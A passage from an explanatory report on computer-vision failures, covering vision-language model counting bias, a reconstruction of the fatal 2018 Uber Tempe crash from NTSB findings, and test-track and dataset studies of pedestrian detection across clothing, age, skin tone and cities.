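If one object has a million training pictures and the other has 100, n is 10,000. Adding 900 pictures of the rare object raises n to about 31,600. Getting the same increase from the common object would take 9 million more pictures. The rare object therefore limits performance, and balancing the number of pictures per object should help more than merely enlarging the collection.

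This is good evidence that CLIP learns objects separately from those that usually appear with them, but the test is fairly lenient. A picture counted as containing an object only if the caption also named it, so many combinations that counted as new may have appeared in training pictures with short captions. Even when a combination of three objects was new, the model may have trained on every pair of them. A model can also find the right picture by checking for each object, without representing how the objects relate.

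Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied properties of a single object, such as its shape and colour. They used simple pictures in which they could choose exactly which combinations of properties to leave out of training. When each property had three values, they trained a network on six of the nine combinations, with each value appearing in two of them, and tested it on the other three. The network was almost perfect on the six combinations it had seen, but on the other three its accuracy fell sharply for at least one of the two properties. For coloured digits, accuracy in recognising the digit dropped by around 78%.

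In another experiment, the network trained on only one combination per value, with up to four times as many pictures of each. Accuracy on new combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This is to be expected, because with one combination per value, all the squares, and nothing else, might be red. Adding combinations worked much better. When the training set covered more than three-quarters of the possible combinations, accuracy on the rest passed 90% on most of the datasets.

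At that point, the networks' representations also had a simple structure, in which the list of numbers for a picture was close to a sum of one list for its shape and one for its colour:

u(blue circle) ≈ u(blue) + u(circle)

A network with this structure can represent a combination it was not trained on. For example, the list for a blue circle equals the list for a blue square plus the list for a red circle, minus the list for a red square. Uselis and colleagues prove that, if the structure is exact and the separate lists are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. CLIP and DINOv2 partly have this structure. With two combinations per value, they exceeded 90% accuracy on some properties, but neither was reliable on all of them. CLIP was better with colour, and DINOv2 was better with shape and orientation.

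CLIP does better with new combinations of objects than with new styles or properties, probably because each object in a new combination still looks much as it did in training. A sketch or an unusual colour changes how the object looks. A pedestrian next to an unfamiliar machine is a new combination of objects, while a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume is closer to a new style or property.

### Familiar things with one change

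Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, changed one detail of something well known and asked large vision-language models to count. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, producing 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five, and discarded unclear pictures by hand. They then asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

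| What the researchers changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| An extra leg on an animal | 2.1% |
| A row or column added to or removed from a game board | 2.3% |
| A detail of a car or shoe logo, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1% |
| A star or stripe on a flag | 9.3% |
| One square in a patterned grid | 22.4% |
| A chess piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |

The study's overall average of 17% also includes optical illusions, where the models scored 51% on questions with two possible answers. Without the illusions, the average is about 11%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

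All five models gave the right count for every unaltered picture, but they could have answered from what they knew about dogs and flags instead of counting. Across all the tests, 76% of the models' answers were the ones that would be right for the usual version of the subject. Printing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, and removing the background raised it from 17% to 38%. Both effects suggest that recognising the subject leads the model to the usual number.

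Poor counting also contributes to the errors. The grids were new patterns that models could not have learned from the web, yet accuracy on them was low, and over half the wrong answers followed the pattern in the surrounding squares. Models trained specifically in counting averaged 36% accuracy, about twice the average of the other five.

The models correctly identified the five-legged dog as a dog, so their concept of a dog, if they have one, survived the change. But they failed to report how this dog differed from the usual one. The visual part of such models may still represent the number of legs. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its representations, and the classifier judged the number of legs correctly 95% of the time, although it might have used traces left by the image editing. If the result holds, the language part gives too little weight to what the visual part has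 detected, much as the vision transformer in Bersch and colleagues' experiment sometimes detected an object but gave the label that suited the scene.

Simple remedies had little effect. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the picture improved accuracy slightly, and showing them examples of altered animals didn't help. Longer written reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some of the questions, but reasoning beyond that length lowered it. When o4-mini could use software to crop and enlarge the picture, it did so for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 2 points.

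In two families of models, the larger versions tended to do worse than the smaller ones, giving the usual answer about 1.26 times as often. Vo and colleagues report similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok-4, both released in the summer of 2025. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the exact scores are out of date, but *CounterCount* (2026) still examines the same bias in how vision-language models count the parts of familiar things.

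## The Tempe crash, in which a pedestrian was labelled vehicle, bicycle and unknown object

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed this sequence from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

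### What the car recorded

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added an experimental driving system. The system drove by itself on mapped routes while an operator in the driver's seat supervised it. The car was heading north at about 44 mph in the right-hand of two through lanes, on a dry road lit by street lamps. Herzberg was walking across its path from the median towards the right-hand kerb. The nearest crosswalk was about 115 metres away.

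The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar on the roof. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. The software combined the sensors' data to detect objects, track their positions and label each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label and sensor | Predicted path of the object | What happened in the car |
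|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Radar estimates the object's speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left lane, beside the car | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between standing still and the left lane | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Standing still | |
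| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Emergency; system holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
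| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Early press accounts give a different order. Fortune (2018), reporting the preliminary findings, says the sensors identified Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and that the system recognised the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report adds the radar's first label and the repeated switching between labels, and changes the time to 1.2 seconds. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told the board meeting that the system "waffled in classifying her", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *NTSB discusses findings on self-driving Uber crash that killed a Tempe woman*.

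### How the changes of label hid her movement

To avoid a moving object, a driving system has to predict where the object will be. Uber's software based this prediction on the object's tracking history, which was the list of its earlier positions, and on a goal, which was the movement the software assumed for objects with that label in that place. For example, it normally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane.

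Tracking history alone can give a fairly good prediction. Let p₁ and p₂ be a person's distances from the median at times t₁ and t₂. If she keeps walking at the same speed v, her distance at a later time t is

p(t) = p₂ + v · (t − t₂), where v = (p₂ − p₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The NTSB places Herzberg about 3 metres from the median's kerb when the radar first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane, about 6 metres from the kerb judging by the lane widths. She had covered 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, a speed of about 1.8 metres per second. At that speed, she would be 13 metres from the kerb 3.9 seconds later, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres. These distances are approximate, but they show that two positions were enough to predict a collision nearly four seconds ahead, without identifying the object.

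The software could not make that prediction because it discarded the tracking history each time the label changed. When the label changed from "vehicle" to "other" at 5.2 seconds, the software treated Herzberg as a new object with no earlier positions from which to measure its speed. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", treated them as standing still, and ignored them as obstacles unless they were already in the car's path.

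At 4.2 seconds before impact, the label changed back to "vehicle", which erased the history again. By 3.9 seconds the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to predict movement, but it predicted movement along the left lane because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles. Over the next second or so the label switched several more times. After each switch, the software predicted either no movement or movement along the left lane, both of which left the car's own lane clear.

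When the software labelled her a bicycle, it made the same two predictions, first that she was standing still and then that she was riding along the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane and the software labelled her "other" again. Because it treated her as stationary, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible.

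A correct label might not have been enough either. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it did not assume by default that they might cross. It might still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed and direction, but only if the label stayed "pedestrian" from one reading to the next.

Each switch of label did damage out of proportion to the change in the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier gives an object a probability of 0.51 for "vehicle" and 0.49 for "bicycle", and a moment later these figures are reversed. The classifier's measurements have barely changed, and the object's past positions are the same. But a system that keeps only the top label and restarts tracking when that label changes discards its record of the object's movement.

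It is uncertain why the labels were so unstable. The software repeatedly chose "vehicle" and never "pedestrian", so the resemblance of someone pushing a bicycle to both a pedestrian and a cyclist does not by itself explain the changes. Distance may have contributed, since the lidar first detected Herzberg about 100 metres away, near the limit of its range, which the NTSB gives as just over 100 metres. Class frequency could also have made "pedestrian" less likely if the software took it into account. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound road, while a later count found only 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in a day. These explanations can't be checked because the NTSB's account doesn't include the probabilities behind the labels or describe Uber's training data.

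### The last 1.2 seconds

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

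Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently, so the rule was partly a response to unreliable recognition. After the one-second delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if this would still prevent the collision. If it wouldn't, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though braking fully would have reduced the force of the impact.

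In Tempe, the one-second delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says that the system alerted the operator when the delay began. The NTSB's final report says that the alert came only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, assuming that the brakes respond instantly, suggests that braking without the delay, but still within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The reduction is small mainly because of the limit on jerk. At 5 m/s³, the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20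 mph. Police found that the car could brake even harder on that road, at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on average.

The design relied on the operator to deal with such an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

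That estimate may expect too much of someone supervising a machine. Visual Expert's review of the human factors in the crash calls both the police report and the NTSB's seriously flawed. It criticises the police for ignoring the documented loss of performance in people who supervise self-driving vehicles. The NTSB does discuss this loss, which researchers call automation complacency, and notes that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Visual Expert reports that the operator later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment.

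The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure "to monitor the driving environment and the operation of the automated driving system", because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists three contributing failures at Uber's self-driving division, all of which it attributes to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. The other contributing factors are Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

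The NTSB leaves the labels and predicted paths out of this statement and discusses them in a separate finding, where it criticises Uber for failing to manage the risk from its system's known limitations. It reasons that an experimental system will make such errors, so its developer has to provide other safeguards. This is a sensible way to decide what a developer should change, but it doesn't measure how much the recognition failure contributed to the crash.

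### Radar and lidar, rather than cameras

The NTSB attributes the first label to the radar and all the later ones to the lidar. In the video from the system's forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, after most of the label changes had happened. The crash is therefore not direct evidence that an image classifier failed on an unusual pedestrian.

The cameras may still have had some influence. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual report on the same crash, describes how the software classified objects by combining data from all three kinds of sensor, using rules that prioritized some sources and recent observations. The report doesn't specify how much each sensor contributed to a particular label. A recording may also differ from the data the software processed. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could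 see considerably more than the car's separate dashboard camera had recorded.

A lidar mainly measures the positions of surfaces and records much less of the texture and colour that help networks classify photographs. A preference for texture, like the one that makes a network label a cat with elephant skin "elephant", therefore probably doesn't explain these labels. A lidar classifier might still have learned only the usual arrangements of points for each label, and so might fail on a person beside a bicycle. The crash is compatible with that explanation, but confirming it would require information about the training data or tests on similar objects.

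The changing labels in the Tempe crash resemble a result from the image experiments. Azulay and Weiss found that moving a photograph by one pixel can change a network's label for it, especially if the photograph is unlike the network's training pictures. In their test a changed label counted only as another error, but in Tempe each change also made the car's software discard its evidence that the object was moving.

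### Could the system recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk?

Many accounts say that the software could label only objects near a crosswalk as pedestrians. NBC Boston attributes this to an NTSB document, and The Hill's *Self-driving car that killed woman couldn't tell she was jaywalking* repeats it. *Blind Spot*, an article in a machine-learning newsletter, goes further and describes a nearby crosswalk as a feature that the model used to classify pedestrians.

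If this were right, Tempe would be an extreme case of a classifier that depends on the background. The software would have ruled out the correct label because of where Herzberg was walking, regardless of what the sensors measured. Bersch and colleagues found that unsuitable backgrounds made image classifiers less accurate, but none of their networks had a rule that excluded a label.

One sentence in the NTSB's final report seems to support the press version. It says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian "because she was crossing N. Mill Avenue at a location without a crosswalk", and that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The NTSB's earlier factual report has nearly the same sentence.

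The rest of the final report contradicts the claim that the software could never label people away from a crosswalk as pedestrians. Its description of path prediction says that the software gave such pedestrians no explicit goal, but might predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The analysis says that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. It attributes the failure to label Herzberg correctly to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

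Uber's later correction supports the same conclusion. According to the NTSB, it allowed the software to assign a goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian detected outside a crosswalk, which changed the software's assumptions about how pedestrians behave. The Hill instead reported that Uber had added jaywalkers to the objects the system recognises, which could easily suggest that the old software had no way to label them.

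The best reading is that the software could label a person away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian but failed to do so for Herzberg, and that it did not account for the possibility that such a person might cross. The sentence with "because" probably conflates the failure to label her with the failure to predict her path. Fortune (2019) was closer in reporting that Uber had not programmed the car "to recognize and react to jaywalkers", although "recognize" has the same ambiguity. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), a post on a system-safety mailing list, suggests that the software had no category for a jaywalking pedestrian. That is right if "category" means a kind of behaviour, but not if it means that the software could not identify a person in the road.

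Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. Their operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber had trained them for such encounters. A lack of examples therefore can't explain the missing goal. But the appearance of a person walking beside a bicycle, seen from the side at night, may have been rare.

### How much did recognition contribute?

The recognition failure was serious, since the system never labelled the pedestrian correctly in 5.6 seconds. It led to a collision through the rules that acted on the label. One way to separate their effects is to ask what would have happened if Uber had changed only the recognition system or only the rules.

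If the software had kept the tracking history each time the label changed, then by 3.9 seconds before impact it would have had enough positions to work out that Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane. But keeping the history might not have been enough on its own. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label remained "bicycle" and the software kept its history. Herzberg walked nearly two metres sideways in that second, yet the predicted path still ran along the left lane. The assumed goal seems to have outweighed the observed movement, so even a stable label can lead to a bad prediction if it brings the wrong goal with it.

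If the software had labelled the victim a pedestrian from the start and kept that label, no lane-following goal would have competed with her observed movement, and the software would have had a better chance of predicting that she would cross. Better recognition would probably have helped, but the design did not guarantee it, and the NTSB says only that the software "might" have predicted the crossing.

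Better braking could have prevented the collision or made it less severe, even with late recognition. The Volvo's own emergency braking could respond to pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Uber and Volvo were concerned that the two sets of radars would interfere with each other, and the car had no rule for choosing between conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

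The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it is better evidence about the braking than about recognising a person in the dark. The car was also travelling at around 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to respond to pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, provided some independent support by driving the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

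When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed both the prediction and the braking. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer held back braking in an emergency, and it braked even when it could only reduce the severity of a collision. Volvo's emergency braking also stayed on. Each change removed a way for a recognition error to lead to a collision, without requiring the classifier to be right. Some driving systems go further and avoid obstacles they cannot label at all.

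Uber also claimed that its newer software would have prevented the crash. At the investigators' request, it simulated the events with a version from September 2018. According to Uber, this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, correctly predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact. From that point, a steady deceleration of about 2.5 m/s², roughly a third of the old limit, would have stopped the car, so the emergency rules would never have applied.

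If the claim is right, early recognition and a correct prediction would have been enough, even without an attentive operator or harder braking. But the simulation doesn't show which of the two made the difference. The new version included changes besides those to the tracking history and goals. It also produced the correct label early, so the simulation didn't test the retained history on the unstable labels it was meant to handle.

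The claim has other weaknesses. Uber ran the simulation itself, and its engineers had known about the crash for six months, so success on this one case is weak evidence that the software would identify other unusual pedestrians. The two NTSB reports also describe the simulation differently. The factual report says that Uber used the sensor data from the crash. If so, the original data contained enough information to identify a pedestrian at 88 metres, and the software failed to use it properly. The final report says that Uber simulated the circumstances, including the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. If that means the sensor data was artificial, it might have been cleaner than the real readings, which would make the pedestrian easier to identify.

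Uber's evidence about false alarms is also limited. The company reported no increase after removing the one-second delay, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. At 45 mph, a car has to respond to objects that are further away and harder to identify, and unnecessary hard braking is more dangerous. A more informative test of the new path prediction would replay the original sequence of labels, including every switch between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and measure how early the system predicted the crossing.

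## Tests of pedestrian detection on people who look unlike the usual examples

Pedestrians are a common class, but a detector may have been trained on hardly any images of children at night or road workers in reflective gear. Investigators of the Tempe crash had one sequence of labels from one car, but on a test track, researchers can repeat the same encounter and change only the pedestrian's clothes.

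### Reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that tests cars for the insurance industry, ran such a test on automatic emergency braking. This system should slow or stop a car if the driver doesn't react to someone in its path. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) covers three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed its path at right angles. The crosswalk was unlit, or lit at either 10 lux or the 20 lux that the US government recommends.

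The dummy wore plain black, plain white, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or the black outfit with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, placed like those on road workers' clothes. Both reflective materials send light back towards its source, so they look very bright in headlights. The table shows how much of its speed each car lost on average with low beams.

| Car | Lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Black with strips |
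|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it once. These rates depend on the mix of outfits and lighting that IIHS chose, so they don't estimate how often the cars would hit people on real roads.

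The most informative comparison is between the black outfit with and without the strips. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for the dummy in black but didn't slow at all once the strips were added. A person wearing strips is still a person, so adding them is a nuisance transformation, and the Mazda's braking was not invariant to it.

It is harder to say which part of the system failed. David Kidd, who wrote the study, says that moving strips help drivers recognise a walking person but "probably confounded" the cars' sensors. IIHS says the reason isn't clear. The detectors may have trained on few people in such clothing, and so learned an appearance for "pedestrian" that doesn't include bright moving bars. The reflections might also have overexposed the camera's picture and hidden the dummy's outline before any network processed it. Or the software might have detected the dummy but not braked,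 because its rules required a steadier track or agreement between sensors.

IIHS measured the cars' speed but did not examine their software, so the test can't show why the cars responded as they did. The results are still evidence against the simplest versions of these explanations. If bright reflections were enough to blind a camera, the Mazda should have slowed less for the jacket than for plain black clothes, but in the two darker conditions it slowed more. The Honda almost stopped for white clothes at 10 lux but did not slow for the jacket at any light level, which suggests that the cars need more than a bright figure against a dark road. A further test could use strips of ordinary white cloth, which would keep the pattern and remove most of the glare. Recording whether the software detected a pedestrian in each run would distinguish failures to detect from failures to brake.

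The Subaru's results show that a production car could already handle all four outfits. The Honda had earned an "advanced" night rating in IIHS's standard tests, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, but that rating did not predict how the car would respond to a reflective jacket. A good score on a fixed test can therefore guarantee little about performance with other clothing. Darkness is a problem even without unusual clothes. Earlier IIHS research found that these braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads. On the unlit track, switching to high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction for the dummy in black from zero to 40%, and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

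### Children, skin tone and darkness

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 street pictures from four collections and compared the results across groups of real people. Four of the detectors find many kinds of object, and the other four are specialised for pedestrians. Two annotators labelled 20,115 people as adults or children, and a third person settled disagreements. The study used only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden.

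A detector marks each person with a box. It gets credit if its box overlaps the annotators' box by enough:

area inside both boxes / area inside either box > 0.5

The miss rate is the share of people for whom no box passes this test. It ignores false alarms, so a detector that often labels objects such as lamp posts as people can still have a low miss rate. The figures are therefore better for comparing groups of people within one detector than for ranking the detectors.

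Li and colleagues later revised the paper under the title *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The table gives the revised version's miss rates for all the children and a random 80% of the adults.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| Faster R-CNN (general) | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX (general) | 12.7% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet (general) | 14.3% | 44.3% |
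| MGAN (pedestrians) | 33.2% | 46.5% |
| ALFNet (pedestrians) | 36.4% | 53.5% |
| CSP (pedestrians) | 37.5% | 50.4% |
| PRNet (pedestrians) | 44.4% | 61.3% |

The eight detectors missed an average of 44% of the children and 24% of the adults. The gap appeared in every detector and, in the first version of the paper, in all four collections.

Children's smaller size could explain much of the gap. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected people both tend to have small boxes, and small objects give a detector less information. The same position error also lowers the overlap score more for a small box. Suppose a detector's box is the right size but 7 pixels too far to the left. For a person 20 pixels wide, the two boxes share 13 of the 27 pixels of width they cover together. That is an overlap of 0.48, which counts as a miss. For a person 40 pixels wide, the overlap is 33/47, or 0.70,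 which counts as a detection. Some of the children counted as missed may therefore have had a box that was slightly out of place.

Li and colleagues didn't compare children and adults of the same height in pixels, which would test whether detectors also have trouble with how children look. They did remove up to 80% of the adults from the test, and the gap between children and adults stayed about the same. This rules out the imbalance in the test pictures as the cause of the gap, but an imbalance in training could still explain it. Only 591 of the 20,115 people were children, and if the training pictures had a similar mix, children were a rare appearance within a common class.

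Which explanation is right matters little to a driver. A child 1.2 metres tall looks as small at 35 metres as an adult of 1.7 metres does at 50, so even a detector that only needs a person to fill a certain number of pixels will find the child later, when the car has less room to stop.

The evidence that detectors miss dark-skinned pedestrians more often is much weaker than the title of Li and colleagues' first version suggests. The claim goes back to *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), which reports that several detectors did worse on pedestrians with the three darker skin types of the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Li and colleagues first reported that their eight detectors missed 38.6% of dark-skinned people and 31.1% of light-skinned people, but almost the whole difference came from YOLOX and RetinaNet. The average gap for the other six was about a quarter of a percentage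 point.

In the revised version, those two detectors no longer show the gap. The revised figures below are for pictures without rain, which are most of the pictures whose weather the annotators could judge.

| Share of people missed | First version: light skin | First version: dark skin | Revised: light skin | Revised: dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1% | 38.8% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 10.8% | 38.8% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
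| Average of all eight | 31.1% | 38.6% | 25.5% | 25.9% |

The revised paper also divides the pictures into three levels of contrast. The average gap was below one point at each level, and at two of them the detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often. The paper no longer reports the original gap of 7.5 points, and the change probably comes from the analysis. Miss rates for children fell between the versions for all four general detectors but stayed the same for the four specialised ones, which suggests that the researchers reran or corrected the general detectors. All the skin-tone data come from one collection, with 789 dark-skinned people, so a difference could still exist with other detectors or in other places.

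The average miss rate of the four specialised detectors rose from 30% by day to 63% at night for adults, and from 49% to 80% for children. The night figures for children are based on only about 70 children. Most of the night pictures also came from a different collection than many of the daytime ones, so light was not the only difference. Rain raised the average miss rate for adults across all eight detectors from 18% to 29%.

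Li and colleagues did not measure detection of people who use wheelchairs or other mobility aids. They say disability is hard to identify consistently in images from a car's camera, and they ask other researchers to build datasets that label it. Wheelchair users present two of the difficulties above, because a seated person is shorter and has a different outline from someone walking. A fair test would have to separate the effects of height and outline, for example by comparing wheelchair users with standing people of the same height in pixels.

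### Detectors on unfamiliar streets

The four detectors designed specifically to find pedestrians did surprisingly badly in Li and colleagues' study. Earlier work suggests a reason. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on one collection of street pictures and tested them on another. Caltech, the smaller of their two main collections, comes from ten hours of video filmed from a car in Los Angeles. CityPersons comes from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries.

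Their measure takes false alarms into account. Every detector attaches a confidence to each box, and an engineer can choose how much confidence to require. Let m(f) be the miss rate when the setting lets through f false boxes per picture. The score averages m over several settings between one false box per hundred pictures and one per picture, using logarithms:

score = exp[ (1/n) Σᵢ log m(fᵢ) ]

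A detector that misses 40% of people at one setting and 10% at another gets a score of √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. Lower scores are better. The results below are for people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

| Detector | Trained and tested on CityPersons | Trained on Caltech, tested on CityPersons | Trained and tested on Caltech | Trained on CityPersons, tested on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
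| BGCNet (pedestrians) | 8.8% | 41.4% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| CSP (pedestrians) | 11.0% | 43.7% | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 11.2% | 36.5% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| Faster R-CNN (general) | 16.4% | 40.8% | 9.7% | 11.8% |

People in Los Angeles and Germany look much the same, so a detector with an invariant concept of a person should lose little accuracy when it moves from one to the other. Detectors trained on Caltech's Los Angeles images had error rates on CityPersons' German images two and a half to nearly five times as high as those of detectors trained on CityPersons. But Caltech shows only 1,273 different people, compared with 19,238 in CityPersons, and detectors trained on CityPersons lost far less accuracy when tested on Caltech. Caltech's narrow range of examples therefore seems to be much of the problem.

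Hasan and colleagues also blame the design of the specialised detectors, which they think engineers had fitted too closely to the standard tests. The specialised detector BGCNet uses the same underlying network as Cascade R-CNN, but it was better on familiar streets and worse on unfamiliar ones. A closer comparison, of one older detector with and without its adjustments for pedestrians, gave mixed results. The adjustments made it worse when it was trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech (21.1% with them, 17.6% without) but better in the opposite direction (46.9% with them, 52.4% without).

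Some failures on a new dataset may come from how a detector draws boxes rather than from whether it finds people. Caltech and CityPersons give every person's box the same proportions, and CSP's design relies on such fixed proportions. On EuroCity Persons, a larger European dataset that doesn't fix them, CSP scored 19.4% even after training on that dataset, worse than Cascade R-CNN's 6.9% (lower is better). CSP may have found many of the people it was counted as missing but drawn boxes of the wrong shape.

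Training on more varied pictures helped a great deal. When Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN only on Wider Pedestrian, a collection of street and surveillance pictures showing some 287,000 people, it scored 3.2% on Caltech, better than the 6.2% it scored when trained on Caltech itself. On the more demanding CityPersons, it scored 16.0%, worse than when it was trained on CityPersons itself. When trained first on Wider Pedestrian and then on EuroCity Persons, the detector scored 2.5% on Caltech, where human observers scored 0.88%, and 9.7% on CityPersons, without training on either dataset.

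This is expected if a detector has to cover the range of people's appearances, and it is hopeful because developers can collect more varied pictures. The result holds for people in plain view, but for people only 20% to 65% visible, the same detector still scored 31.0% on Caltech and 37.7% on CityPersons. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) repeats the comparison between collections and again finds that general detectors usually transfer better. The detectors that Hasan and colleagues tested date from 2020 or earlier, so newer ones may well score better.

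### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Sometimes an image shows too little of a person or vehicle for any detector to find. That is the concern in a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only system that steers and brakes while a driver supervises it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. In one of them, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian.

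In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, which involved one death and one injury. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency is examining whether six more crashes are related.

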